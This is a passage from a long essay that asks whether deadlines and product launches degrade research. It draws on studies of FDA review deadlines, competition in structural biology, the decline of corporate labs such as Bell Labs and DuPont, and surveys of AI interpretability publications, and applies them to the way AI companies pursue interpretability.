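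Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that approvals clustered just before these deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. A longer follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs still awaiting approval, the chance of approval in a given month was about eight times higher in month six than in month four. By month eight it had fallen almost twelvefold. Before the law there was no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak came at month twelve under the first limit and moved to month ten when the limit did. This pattern is hard to explain without the deadlines.

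Whether the rush harmed patients is harder to establish. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. Safety withdrawals and new "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were both more common among the drugs approved close to the deadline.

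The FDA disputed the original result almost immediately. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, objected that the agency approves nearly all new drugs when the deadline arrives or shortly beforehand, which makes the rest a small and possibly unusual comparison group. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) later analysed an internal FDA database in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* and found no link between the timing of a review and either boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. Two of the five researchers had co-written an earlier challenge to the Harvard figures. In the same year, a separate team led by Nicholas Downing followed every new drug and biological treatment that the FDA had approved over ten years (reported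 in HealthDay, 2017).

| Study | Sample | Later safety problems |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 | Near the deadline, odds of a new black-box warning 3.27 times as high and odds of withdrawal 6.92 times as high |
| Schick and colleagues | 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009 | No association with review timing |
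| Downing's team, in HealthDay | 222 treatments approved from 2001 to 2010 | Rate 1.9 times as high near the deadline, but less than half as high after reviews shorter than 200 days |

The failure to replicate is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 11 of the 219 drugs in the FDA database were withdrawn. Suppose half the drugs had been approved near a deadline, and 7 of the 11 withdrawals were in that half. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time, so a sample this small could easily miss a real doubling of the risk. The original claim has the same problem. If withdrawals were about as common among the 337 drugs, the sevenfold estimate is based on fewer than 20 withdrawals, and its exact size is unreliable. Downing's figure of 1.9 is more believable because it also includes the FDA's safety announcements, for a total of 123 events.

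However, the low rate of problems after short reviews may mean that straightforward drugs pass quickly and difficult ones take up all the time available. In that case, drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems even if nobody had hurried. Carpenter and colleagues also matched drugs on their recorded characteristics, but no database includes a reviewer's private sense that an application is troublesome.

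In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) examined drug approvals around dates unrelated to official review deadlines. Across the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with about 8.3% if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before holidays. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before the Lunar New Year only in Asia.

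Regulators in these countries have no annual quota to fill, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials want to finish pending applications before a break. Regulators approved especially many drugs in December when they had approved few earlier in the year, and the drugs approved in those crowded Decembers had still more reported side effects. The December drugs were no more chemically novel than others, and companies did not appear to time their applications to arrive at the end of the year.

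The study's measure of harm has a weakness, because popular drugs collect more reports of side effects when more people use them. A check against data on drug use in the United States reduces that worry but doesn't remove it. The study also lacks data on the benefits of earlier approval and on when regulators rejected drugs. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried December might even do some good. Still, the finding matters for companies that describe their launch dates as flexible, because a date can affect how much care people take even when missing it carries no penalty.

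Carpenter and colleagues suggest that care may be lost in the last steps of a drug review. Officials settle the wording of a drug's label, including its warnings, at the end of the review, and they may also consult outside advisers late in the process. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about rushing labels and having too little time for advisers. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed before the law. The evidence that committees met even less often for approvals close to a deadline was weak, reaching statistical significance in one of two models. Interpretability audits also leave some steps until last, such as stating the limits of a finding and showing it to someone outside the team, and these would be natural places to look for the effects of haste.

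Faster research is not necessarily worse. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, studied the FDA's "breakthrough" programme, which gives companies with promising drugs more intensive advice during their trials. The programme cut clinical development time by 23% with no measurable effect on later safety. Companies with little experience gained most, and trials became simpler in design. The programme shortened the work by changing how people did it, whereas a review deadline only sets when the work must stop. The safety result calls for some caution, because serious problems are rare and a modest increase could go unnoticed in the FDA's own database. The study measured quality and speed, but not whether companies went on to choose different drugs.

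### Racing to publish first

Even without a deadline, scientists hurry when another team might publish first. This matters for interpretability, where several companies and many university groups work on similar problems. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examined how such races affect structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The study used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with standard measures of how accurately each structure fits the experimental data. These measures let outsiders judge the quality of an answer without relying on citations, which is rarely possible.

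In Hill and Stein's model, scientists first decide whether to take on a project and then how long to let it mature. Each additional week improves the result but also gives a rival time to finish. Suppose a structure is worth 80 if a team publishes now and 90 if it works for another month. If losing the race would halve the value, the team should wait only when the chance of losing during that month is below 22%:

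90 × (1 − 0.5*p*) > 80, so *p* < 0.22

If losing would reduce the value by only a fifth, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing is no more than about 56%. These numbers are invented, but they show that people's beliefs about the penalty for losing can matter as much as the number of rivals.

Hill and Stein estimated each protein's scientific potential from what was known before work on its structure began. Proteins with more potential drew more competing teams, which determined the structures faster and less accurately. Hill and Stein put the cost of improving these poorer structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971.

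Hill and Stein also tested whether the link between high potential and poor quality arises only because important proteins are harder to work on. They looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about being first, such as those at structural genomics centres, which set out to determine large numbers of structures. The link was weaker for these scientists, though it should have been just as strong if difficulty explained everything. The comparison is persuasive but imperfect, since the two groups may also differ in their equipment and in the proteins they take on.

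This study measures both outcomes, and they move in opposite directions. The most valuable questions attracted the most scientists, so competition did not drive them towards trivial proteins, but they answered those questions in a hurry. The same could happen in interpretability if a launch draws a team's attention to an important behaviour but leaves too little time to explain it properly. Counting the topics of published papers would not reveal that the work was rushed.

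A separate study of the same archive, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), measured what happens to teams that lose the race to publish first. They were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, although the winners received more attention. The penalty for losing is thus much smaller than in a winner-take-all contest. For a result about an unreleased model, the equivalent of losing is missing the launch decision, and that penalty may be nearly total, even if the analysis later becomes a good paper.

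### Fast experiments on short-lived models

The evidence on quality probably transfers best to audits. Regulators in several countries hurry as a deadline approaches, with or without a formal penalty, and there is no obvious reason interpretability researchers would not do the same. The size of the effect may differ, however. Drug reviewers work through applications of up to 100,000 pages and usually cannot run a new experiment when something puzzles them. An interpretability researcher with access to the model often can, and may have the result the same week.

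That speed also changes what counts as a short horizon, because in Manso's model the value of exploring depends on how many attempts remain rather than how many weeks. Suppose a biology experiment takes six months and an interpretability experiment takes three days. A five-year HHMI appointment then leaves time for 10 biology experiments, while six weeks before a launch leave time for 14 interpretability experiments. The Anthropic team's horizon of 6 to 18 months would allow roughly 60 to 180, so by this count company researchers would be under less time pressure than HHMI investigators.

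The count is too generous, though, because researchers also have to build tools, think of explanations and work out why their early ideas were wrong, and fast computers alone don't speed up that work. Still, the speed of the experiments means that the HHMI result gives no reason to think five years is the right length for an interpretability project. It also suggests that most interpretability work has no close equivalent to the delay in Budish and colleagues' study, where companies have to wait to see whether patients survive. A better comparison is a structural biologist deciding whether to spend another month on a structure that is already good enough to publish.

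The objects of study differ even more between these sciences and interpretability. A protein will have the same shape in ten years, and research on tumours will still be relevant. If a hurried team gets a protein's structure wrong, another team can redo it, and everyone benefits from the correction. But few people will want a better explanation of a model that its maker has already replaced.

None of these studies could capture how the rapid replacement of models affects which questions researchers choose, and the effect need not favour shallow ones. For example, a finding about one model might be worth 4 units a month while that model is in use, and a general finding only 1 unit a month, but for 24 months. If models last a year, the narrow finding is worth 48 units in total and the general one 24. If models last three months, the narrow finding is worth only 12, while the general one is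 still worth 24. Faster releases should therefore make a sensible company more interested in findings that apply to the next model, although each approaching launch also makes a quick answer more tempting. Which effect is stronger depends on how the company gives credit and whether the supposedly general finding still holds when the model changes.

Short-lived models also make it harder to detect bad work. Downing's team could follow drugs for a median of 11.7 years, long enough for withdrawals and warnings to accumulate. A model that customers use for half a year may disappear before anyone discovers what its audit missed. A company that keeps its old models could make up for this by choosing some past audits at random and giving researchers six months to repeat each one without a launch deadline. Contradictions between the new and old answers would directly measure how much haste had harmed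 the audits. The company would still have to ask the researchers which questions they had never started.

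## The record of basic research in company laboratories

Company laboratories have a long enough record to show what happens to a research programme when the company behind it changes, unlike a laboratory game, which lasts an hour, or a drug review, which takes about a year. Several large American companies supported basic research for decades and then cut it back, and economists have used papers, patents and share prices to measure the cuts.

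### How telephone bills paid for physics

AT&T had a regulated monopoly on American telephone service, and from 1925 Bell Labs was its research and development branch. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bell Labs*, AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, paid the staff who developed its products, while AT&T paid the staff who did research and systems engineering and recovered the cost through customers' monthly bills. Researchers' salaries therefore did not depend on the division that was waiting for a product.

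Only about 1,300 of Bell Labs' 24,000 staff worked in research, according to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*, written after AT&T had broken up. The magazine describes their funding as a "research tax" on every call and sale, which AT&T could charge because it was a regulated monopoly. In *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, a letter in Physics Today, Michael Riordan also argues that the monopoly's steady income let managers support risky projects that might not pay off for decades, if ever. Butler (2010), replying under the same title, agrees but adds that AT&T often delayed introducing its laboratory's inventions, because a monopoly could spread out new products to protect its returns. Researchers were therefore free from product schedules partly because AT&T did not have to hurry its products.

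The separation applied more to money and timetables than to people. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) recounts that the transistor needed physicists, chemists and metallurgists. Bell's metallurgists had learned to purify semiconductors while making radar parts during the Second World War, and their later methods for refining and growing crystals made the transistor a commercial success.

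In the 1930s the laboratories of General Electric, RCA and DuPont rivalled Bell Labs, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* dates the decline of long-term physical science at General Electric, Westinghouse and other companies to the 1980s, and lists tax changes, foreign competition and investors' demands as causes alongside the 1984 breakup of AT&T. The breakup is therefore a poor test of what monopoly income did for research.

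### Two attempts to trace technology back to research

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to measure how much research with no application in view had contributed to finished technology. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, was the first of these studies. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment for science or technology that their older versions had lacked. They traced each advance to "events", meaning the appearance of a new idea and the work that first tested it. They documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what an exhaustive search would have found, and ignored everything before 1945.

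Of these events, 61% aimed to meet a specific weapon requirement. Basic research aimed at an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A version that circulated in 1966 called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small". After the National Science Foundation (NSF) and another federal science office expressed concern, the Pentagon rewrote the passage to say that science had contributed most when it was "oriented", according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019).

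The NSF, which funds undirected research, commissioned a study of its own, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covered five inventions: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemical technique). The researchers traced some of them back to the 1850s. Their history of ferrites, which were used in early computer memory, runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in the early 1950s. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, they classed about 70% of all the events they traced as "non-mission" research, done for understanding without special regard to use.

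The timing of the events helps to explain the disagreement. These are the shares that had already happened at three points before the invention, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine gives them:

| Years before the invention | Non-mission research | Mission-oriented research |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

A study that looks back only 20 years would miss 70% of the non-mission events in TRACES. Out of 100 TRACES events, 70 were non-mission, and the study would include 21 of them. The other 30 were mission-oriented research or later development. If all 30 fell within those 20 years, the non-mission share would be 41% (21 of 51). If they were spread over time like the mission-oriented research, the study would include about 19 of them, and the non-mission share would be 53%.

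The shorter window therefore explains a large drop, but 41% is still far from "very small". The choice of technologies probably explains much of the rest. Hindsight examined upgrades to existing weapons, such as the second Minuteman missile, while TRACES examined new inventions. TRACES also let each team classify events in its own way. Each agency had an interest in the answer it got. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, one critic objected that Hindsight gave every event equal weight, even though one of its few basic-science events was the transistor. Both studies began with successes, so neither could estimate how often either kind of research fails.

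IEEE Technology and Society Magazine defends the 20-year window by pointing out that Hindsight's events became rarer towards the start of it. If older science had mattered greatly to these weapons, events should have become more common there. The magazine concludes that the studies are complementary, and that basic science is important to the arrival of a technology but much less important to its later improvement. If that is right, a company that judged interpretability research by what had helped its last few audits would be repeating Hindsight with a window of months, and would mostly credit improvements to familiar tools.

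Hindsight also contains evidence that schedules can prompt research. For the Lance and Minuteman II missiles, 41% and 60% of the events happened after development had started, because engineers discovered that they needed knowledge nobody had. But the most widely used science, including information theory and the physics behind the transistor, was mostly independent of any particular weapon, though the people guiding it knew in detail what problems design engineers faced. That resembles both Stokes's use-inspired basic research and the research at Bell Labs.

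### The decline in company science

In the 1960s DuPont's scientists published more articles in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. By Arora and Belenzon's count, the company's scientific articles fell from 749 in 1994 to 245 in 2015, while its annual American patents more than doubled between 1994 and 2012.

The same thing happened across much of American industry. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, used authors' affiliations to match 452,297 scientific articles from 1980 to 2006 to more than 4,000 listed companies. The average number of papers per company fell, partly because new companies published little. But companies that had already been publishing in the early 1980s also cut back by about 25% per decade, from roughly 19 papers a year to 14. The number of papers in high-impact journals fell by about a third,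 while the number in low-impact journals hardly changed. A journal's impact is a crude measure of depth, but this pattern is consistent with a retreat from deep questions.

A company might publish less because research has become less valuable to it or more expensive, or because it now keeps its results secret. Arora and colleagues use stock-market values to distinguish these explanations. If new research had become more expensive, a company's existing scientific strength would be harder to replace, and investors should value it more. Instead, the stock-market value associated with one paper at an established research company fell from about $900,000 in the first decade to about $295,000 by the end of the second. The value associated with patents did not fall.

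Secrecy is also a poor explanation. If companies still wanted research but had stopped publishing it, they should have kept paying extra for businesses with strong scientific records. Buyers did pay extra in the earlier half of the acquisitions, but the premium fell to about zero in the later half. Scientists at companies bought between 1997 and 2004 also published about a third less afterwards, whereas earlier purchases were not followed by such a drop.

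Science remained useful to inventors. Companies' patents cited scientific papers more often over time, and the average age of those papers stayed at about ten years. But companies seemed to gain less from doing the science in-house. These are correlations, and investors can misjudge work that takes decades to pay off, but the share prices and the acquisitions both suggest this decline.

Arora and colleagues discuss several reasons for the lower reward without testing them. Companies could more easily buy inventions from outside, and shorter technology cycles made buying quicker than doing the research themselves. Companies had also narrowed their range of products, so an unexpected discovery was less likely to suit one. An earlier version of the study, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), linked the decline to this narrowing and to globalization. Arora and Belenzon add that between 1985 and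 2015 rivals' use of a company's science grew faster than the company's own, which is the spillover problem Nelson described in 1959. Government demand also weakened. Follow-on contracts awarded without competition, which had rewarded companies for winning research races, fell from nearly 60% of federal contracts in 1980 to about 30% by the mid-1990s.

Pressure from impatient investors is the explanation that most resembles a release deadline, and the evidence for it is mixed. Arora and colleagues found that publications by European companies fell at about the same rate whether or not the companies were listed on a stock market. Unlisted companies have no share price to protect each quarter, so shareholder pressure cannot fully explain the decline.

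In 1989, IBM began requiring its scientists to earn 25% to 50% of their performance "points" through patents. Patenting rose sharply, and scientists wrote fewer technical disclosures, which reported minor findings. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this shift when an employer rewards one kind of output. But the number of scientific papers from IBM kept rising until 1992, when it reached 1,212, and then fell to 602 in 2006. IBM had also told its research units to become more commercial, so the points system may not have caused the later fall.

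### Did the research move elsewhere?

The decline may be a division of labour in which universities do the science, start-ups turn it into inventions, and large companies develop and sell the products. If the research has only moved elsewhere, a company can give up deep questions without society losing the answers. Arora and Belenzon give the example of the Covid-19 vaccines. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did some of the foundational work, start-ups including BioNTech developed ways to deliver the vaccine safely, and Pfizer handled testing, production and distribution. In a survey that Arora and colleagues cite, 49% of innovating American companies said their most important new product in 2007 to 2009 had come from outside the company.

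The same economists doubt that the replacement is complete. In a 2019 working paper, Arora, Belenzon, Patacconi and a fourth co-author argued that universities seldom produce knowledge in a form that companies can readily use, and that small firms lack the scale and mix of disciplines of the old laboratories. In *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) found that patents now draw less on novel science, and that this drop is correlated with large companies' withdrawal from research. The two trends could have a common cause, such as novel science becoming harder to apply.

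In interpretability, a handover depends on access to models. A university chemist could make and study polymers without DuPont's permission. A university interpretability group can likewise study open models, and may answer general questions about neural networks with them, but it needs a company's permission to examine the internals of an unreleased model. The easiest questions to hand over are therefore those whose answers apply across models, provided that someone outside the company has the money and computing power to pursue them.

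### What kept company research going

The surviving accounts suggest that four conditions helped basic research last. These accounts cover a few famous laboratories that often had all four conditions at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The evidence on AI companies used for comparison is mostly about Anthropic.

| Condition | Older laboratories | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | AT&T had a monopoly, and DuPont faced little competition for nylon | Few companies build the most advanced models, but they compete hard |
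| Separate budget | AT&T paid for research and Western Electric for product development | Anthropic supported interpretability for years without a commercial return |
| Freedom to publish | Bell Labs prized being first or best in published work | Anthropic's chief executive said it had published all its interpretability work |
| Internal users | Telephone engineers and manufacturers | Teams that audit models and investigate incidents |

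In a public interview in early 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that interpretability had "no commercial value" for the first four years or so. He said that Anthropic kept a team on it throughout despite fierce competition, and published the work because understanding models is a public good. If so, a company can fund basic research without market power, at least while it is growing fast and investors are willing to fund it. Amodei was answering a question about whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing, so his account deserves some caution. Even if a company publishes all its finished work, its researchers are not free to publish anything they choose, because companies limit what they disclose about their models.

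Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by about six months over safety, at a commercial cost. So launch dates can move, but that delay came just before ChatGPT appeared, when Anthropic had no product on the market and no customers waiting for the next one.

Having internal users is the best-documented condition, and history suggests that it helps. Xerox's laboratory invented the graphical user interface, but the invention lay outside the company's main business, and Apple and Microsoft made the money from it. Google's computer scientists had users inside the company when they worked on machine translation. According to Arora and Belenzon, the company's engineers rewrote their code and adapted custom chips for the project. Similarly, a company would find it hard to dismiss an interpretability team as a luxury if the team's tools caught a dangerous behaviour before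 launch.

However, internal users also bring their timetables. At Bell Labs, a separate source of funding limited that pressure, and Anthropic's four years of patience are not an equivalent safeguard. A company can keep a research team, and even enlarge it, while changing what it works on. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recently changed direction without closing their interpretability teams, so a record of job cuts would miss both changes. A better sign of lasting commitment would be money and staff that a company reserves for long projects and leaves in place through several launches.

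## What AI companies and other groups publish on interpretability

Outsiders can rarely see how much money a company reserves for long projects, but they can count its papers. Several groups have counted AI safety papers, usually with a category for interpretability. They sort papers by topic, mostly from titles and abstracts, so none of their counts measures *S*, the share of shallow questions. But the counts can show whether company researchers choose different topics from researchers with no product to launch.

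### Companies and universities compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

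A search of titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "interpretability" kept about half the papers. A language model then removed those that weren't about safety or reliability and assigned each of the remaining 1,178 to one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment (making models behave as people intend), ethics and bias, privacy and security, interpretability and transparency, policy and governance, the safety of AI agents, and risks that appear once a product is in use.

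Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half a paper. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Companies concentrated on testing and alignment, while ethics and bias had become mainly university subjects.

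Strauss and colleagues give no percentage for interpretability. A chart of the companies' papers appears to rank it fourth of the eight categories, behind testing, alignment, and privacy and security.

They argue that business incentives increasingly shape what companies study, and that companies study models in the laboratory but neglect what happens when people use them, for example in medicine or finance. This differs from the claim about release deadlines, because what they call "pre-deployment" work includes both a slow study of a small model and an audit in the week before a launch. Only 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with models in use, and the split was roughly the same at companies and universities. They also blame the field's long-standing concern with catastrophic risks, which can influence researchers wherever they work.

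Another problem is that each paper gets only one category. The alignment category includes deception, so the language model could have put a paper about a deception probe under alignment. If interpretability researchers turned to practical safety tasks, their papers might no longer be counted as interpretability, even though the researchers were still in the field.

The data also stop in March 2025, before Google DeepMind announced its change of direction and Lindsey described Anthropic's. The most direct comparison of companies with universities therefore covers only work published before the shift.

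An earlier survey has the same limitation. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen of them (24%) were on mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings. Only research on human feedback had more papers, with 31.

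Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest this may reflect Anthropic's values and history more than any general business incentive, because few customers notice such research and its commercial benefits are indirect.

A few missing papers can change these figures a lot. Commenting on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a forum post about the survey, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team estimated that the survey had missed about half of the team's output, and listed five papers and two blog posts. One of the survey's authors replied that they had found papers through keywords in titles and links on company websites, and that most of the papers Conmy listed had neither. The survey did include one of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, because Anthropic called it a paper on its website. Adding Conmy's seven items would raise interpretability's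 share from 24% to 30% and reduce Anthropic's part of it from about two-thirds to about half.

### Is interpretability's share rising or falling?

Newer counts extend to 2025 and 2026, but they cover the whole field and don't compare companies with universities over time. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, mainly to find out whether safety research addresses racial harm. A forum post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, reports a similar analysis of 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences.

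Two other projects measured growth. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) looks for subjects that suddenly grow, and *A genealogy of AI safety* uses search terms to count preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before formal publication.

| Source | Papers covered | Interpretability's share or total |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 safety papers from three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | 24% |
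| Silva | 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 55.9% in 2020, 32.5% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2,328 safety papers from three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | 28% over the whole period |
| *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* | Papers from three venues | 100 papers in 2025, after growing 3.7-fold |
| *A genealogy of AI safety* | Preprints on the server arXiv | About 34 in 2020, 657 in 2025 |

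Silva's percentage fell even though the number of interpretability papers grew more than twentyfold, from about 19 in 2020 to about 420 in 2025. The rest of safety research grew faster, from about 15 papers to about 870.

In the forum post's data, by contrast, the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them), and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva classified much of the robustness research as reliability rather than safety, so interpretability made up a larger share of the early papers in Silva's count. Both counts found only a few dozen safety papers in 2020, so a few classification decisions could change the trend.

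The totals for 2025 vary for similar reasons. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a keyword search for "mechanistic interpretability" brings in medical papers about biological mechanisms, but adding "neural networks" loses relevant papers that don't use the standard label.

Interpretability grew rapidly by every count that tracks totals, and much of the wider growth in safety research came from outside the best-known organisations. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 in the forum post had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on the post's list, which includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of the others may have come from companies missing from the list, and the post estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Even so, most of the researchers who wrote the new papers probably had no launch to prepare for.

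### A small sample from different groups

None of these counts follows individual groups through 2025 and 2026. The six works below are examples selected for variety, so they can't show how common any kind of research is.

Four of the six publications come from companies, and the other two come mainly from universities and research institutes. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability findings often fail to generalise and that researchers claim more than their evidence supports. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and asks whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

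| Work | Group | Models studied | Question | Link to a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Circuits Updates*, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Why does a harmful framing make the model do worse on a test? | None known; the model was already on sale |
| *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026 | Anthropic | Several Claude models | What do a model's activations represent? | Auditors used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 |
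| *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025 | Google DeepMind | None in particular | Which problems should the team work on? | None direct |
| Research on sparse circuits, 2025 | OpenAI | Small models trained for the purpose | How does a network carry out a simple task? | None direct |
| Joshi and colleagues, February 2026 | Universities and research institutes | None in particular | What evidence does each kind of claim need? | None |
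| Barez and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly universities | A survey of many | Does understanding models make them safer? | None |

Only the autoencoder paper is directly linked to a launch, and its method works on more than one model. Anthropic also studied refusal in a model it was already selling, and OpenAI used small models that were easier to understand than its products. Company researchers evidently can publish work that has little to do with the next release, but the sample can't show how much else they worked on.

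The groups also overlap. Barez's co-authors include researchers from the non-profits EleutherAI and LawZero and the start-up Martian, and one author lists both MIT and Anthropic as affiliations. MATS, a fellowship programme, led 48 of the safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, slightly more than Google DeepMind's 42. But Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 papers, and the post attributes the companies' higher totals to how often their staff mentor and write with outsiders. If mentors help choose the questions, a company's priorities can influence fellows who have no release deadlines of their own, and comparing companies with outsiders would then underestimate the effect of those deadlines.

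Another reason interpretability start-ups are an imperfect comparison group is that even those without a model to launch may have to impress customers or investors by a certain date. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists several that began in 2024, including Goodfire, Guide Labs, Tilde and Simplex. It also reports that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups of all kinds and expect a return. Non-profits have to renew grants, although a grant is less likely to tie them to one model.

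Frequent launches make it hard to test whether papers cluster around them. If a company launches a model every 26 weeks, about 15% of its papers would appear within two weeks before or after a launch by chance. With a launch every 6 weeks, the figure rises to 67%. By October 2026, launches were so frequent that almost every date was close to one, so the test would have been useless.

Older papers would make a better test, but there are too few. Even with a launch every 26 weeks, a researcher would need about 50 papers from one company to have a good chance of noticing that launches had doubled the rate. Delaney and colleagues count 12 interpretability papers from Anthropic over 31 months.

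It would be more useful to record how old each model was when the research appeared and whether the researchers repeated their finding on another model. That would come closer to measuring depth, but it would require reading the papers in full.

### Did groups without launches change too?

Many people outside the companies also think interpretability should prove its practical worth. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that people should judge interpretability by what they can do with its explanations, as well as by how well it explains models. The paper does not call for immediate results from every project, and it accepts that exploration has value. Its argument draws on discussions at a workshop during ICML in July 2025, several months before Google DeepMind announced its new direction.

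Joshi and colleagues trace the idea of pragmatic interpretability to research from 2017 and 2018 that treated interpretability as something to evaluate by its use. This research predates the current pace of launches, so release deadlines can't be the original reason for the approach, although they may have helped it spread within companies.

Other research had no obvious connection to launches. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews 140 mechanistic studies of how language models handle grammar, a topic of little use in a pre-release audit. Most of the studies analysed fully trained models, but many followed what models learned during training. The studies used more than 80 methods. The review presents this variety as a good thing in a young field, though it may also make it harder to tell whether a result from one study holds in another.

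Barez and colleagues describe six current approaches to interpretability: pragmatic interpretability, ambitious interpretability, studying how models learn, tracing the causes of behaviour over time, getting models to interpret themselves, and automating the research. Ambitious work clearly continues, but the list doesn't show how many people work on each approach.

Weak evidence is not confined to companies either. Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims into three levels, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before. Their example is refusal:

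1. A probe that predicts refusal shows only an association.
2. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have an effect under the conditions tested. That doesn't make them the only mechanism, and the effect may disappear when someone tries a new way of getting around the model's safeguards.
3. A counterfactual claim is about what the model would have done with one particular prompt if its activations had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

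They argue that researchers often have evidence for the first or second level but describe their findings as if they had reached a higher one. When they asked AI models to rate claims from interpretability papers, the models marked between 34% and 66% of the claims as overclaiming. That range is too wide to give a reliable rate, and it doesn't separate company papers from university papers. But the problem affects the field generally, so a shallow finding from a company is not by itself evidence of deadline pressure.

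A proper test would measure how much the share of shallow questions changed in each group:

effect of release dates = (change in *S* at companies) − (change in *S* at comparable groups without launches)

If the share of interpretability work that is shallow rose by 20 percentage points at companies and by 15 points elsewhere, release dates could explain at most 5 of the 20 points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Nobody has measured either increase. The 5-point estimate would also be too low if outsiders had copied the companies.

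### How conference deadlines affect the comparison

University researchers have their own deadlines, roughly one every four months, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS take submissions at different times of year. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, these conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions.

A simple calculation shows how this could favour short projects. Suppose a student has 18 months and every submission has a 25% chance of acceptance. A student who submits a short project to each of four conferences has a 68% chance of at least one acceptance:

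1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

A student who spends the same 18 months on one project and submits it once has a 25% chance of acceptance. Submitting it to three more conferences would raise the chance to 68% but take another year. Reviewers may be more likely to accept a deeper paper. If the long project had a 68% chance at its first submission, the chance of acceptance would give the student no reason to prefer the short projects.

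Missing a conference deadline usually matters much less than missing a launch decision. The paper can go to the next conference a few months later, and it keeps most of its value unless another team publishes first. It also doesn't have to answer a question about a particular unreleased model. Conference deadlines favor projects that fit the calendar and appeal to reviewers, while the most useful work before a launch is whatever helps with the decision to release.

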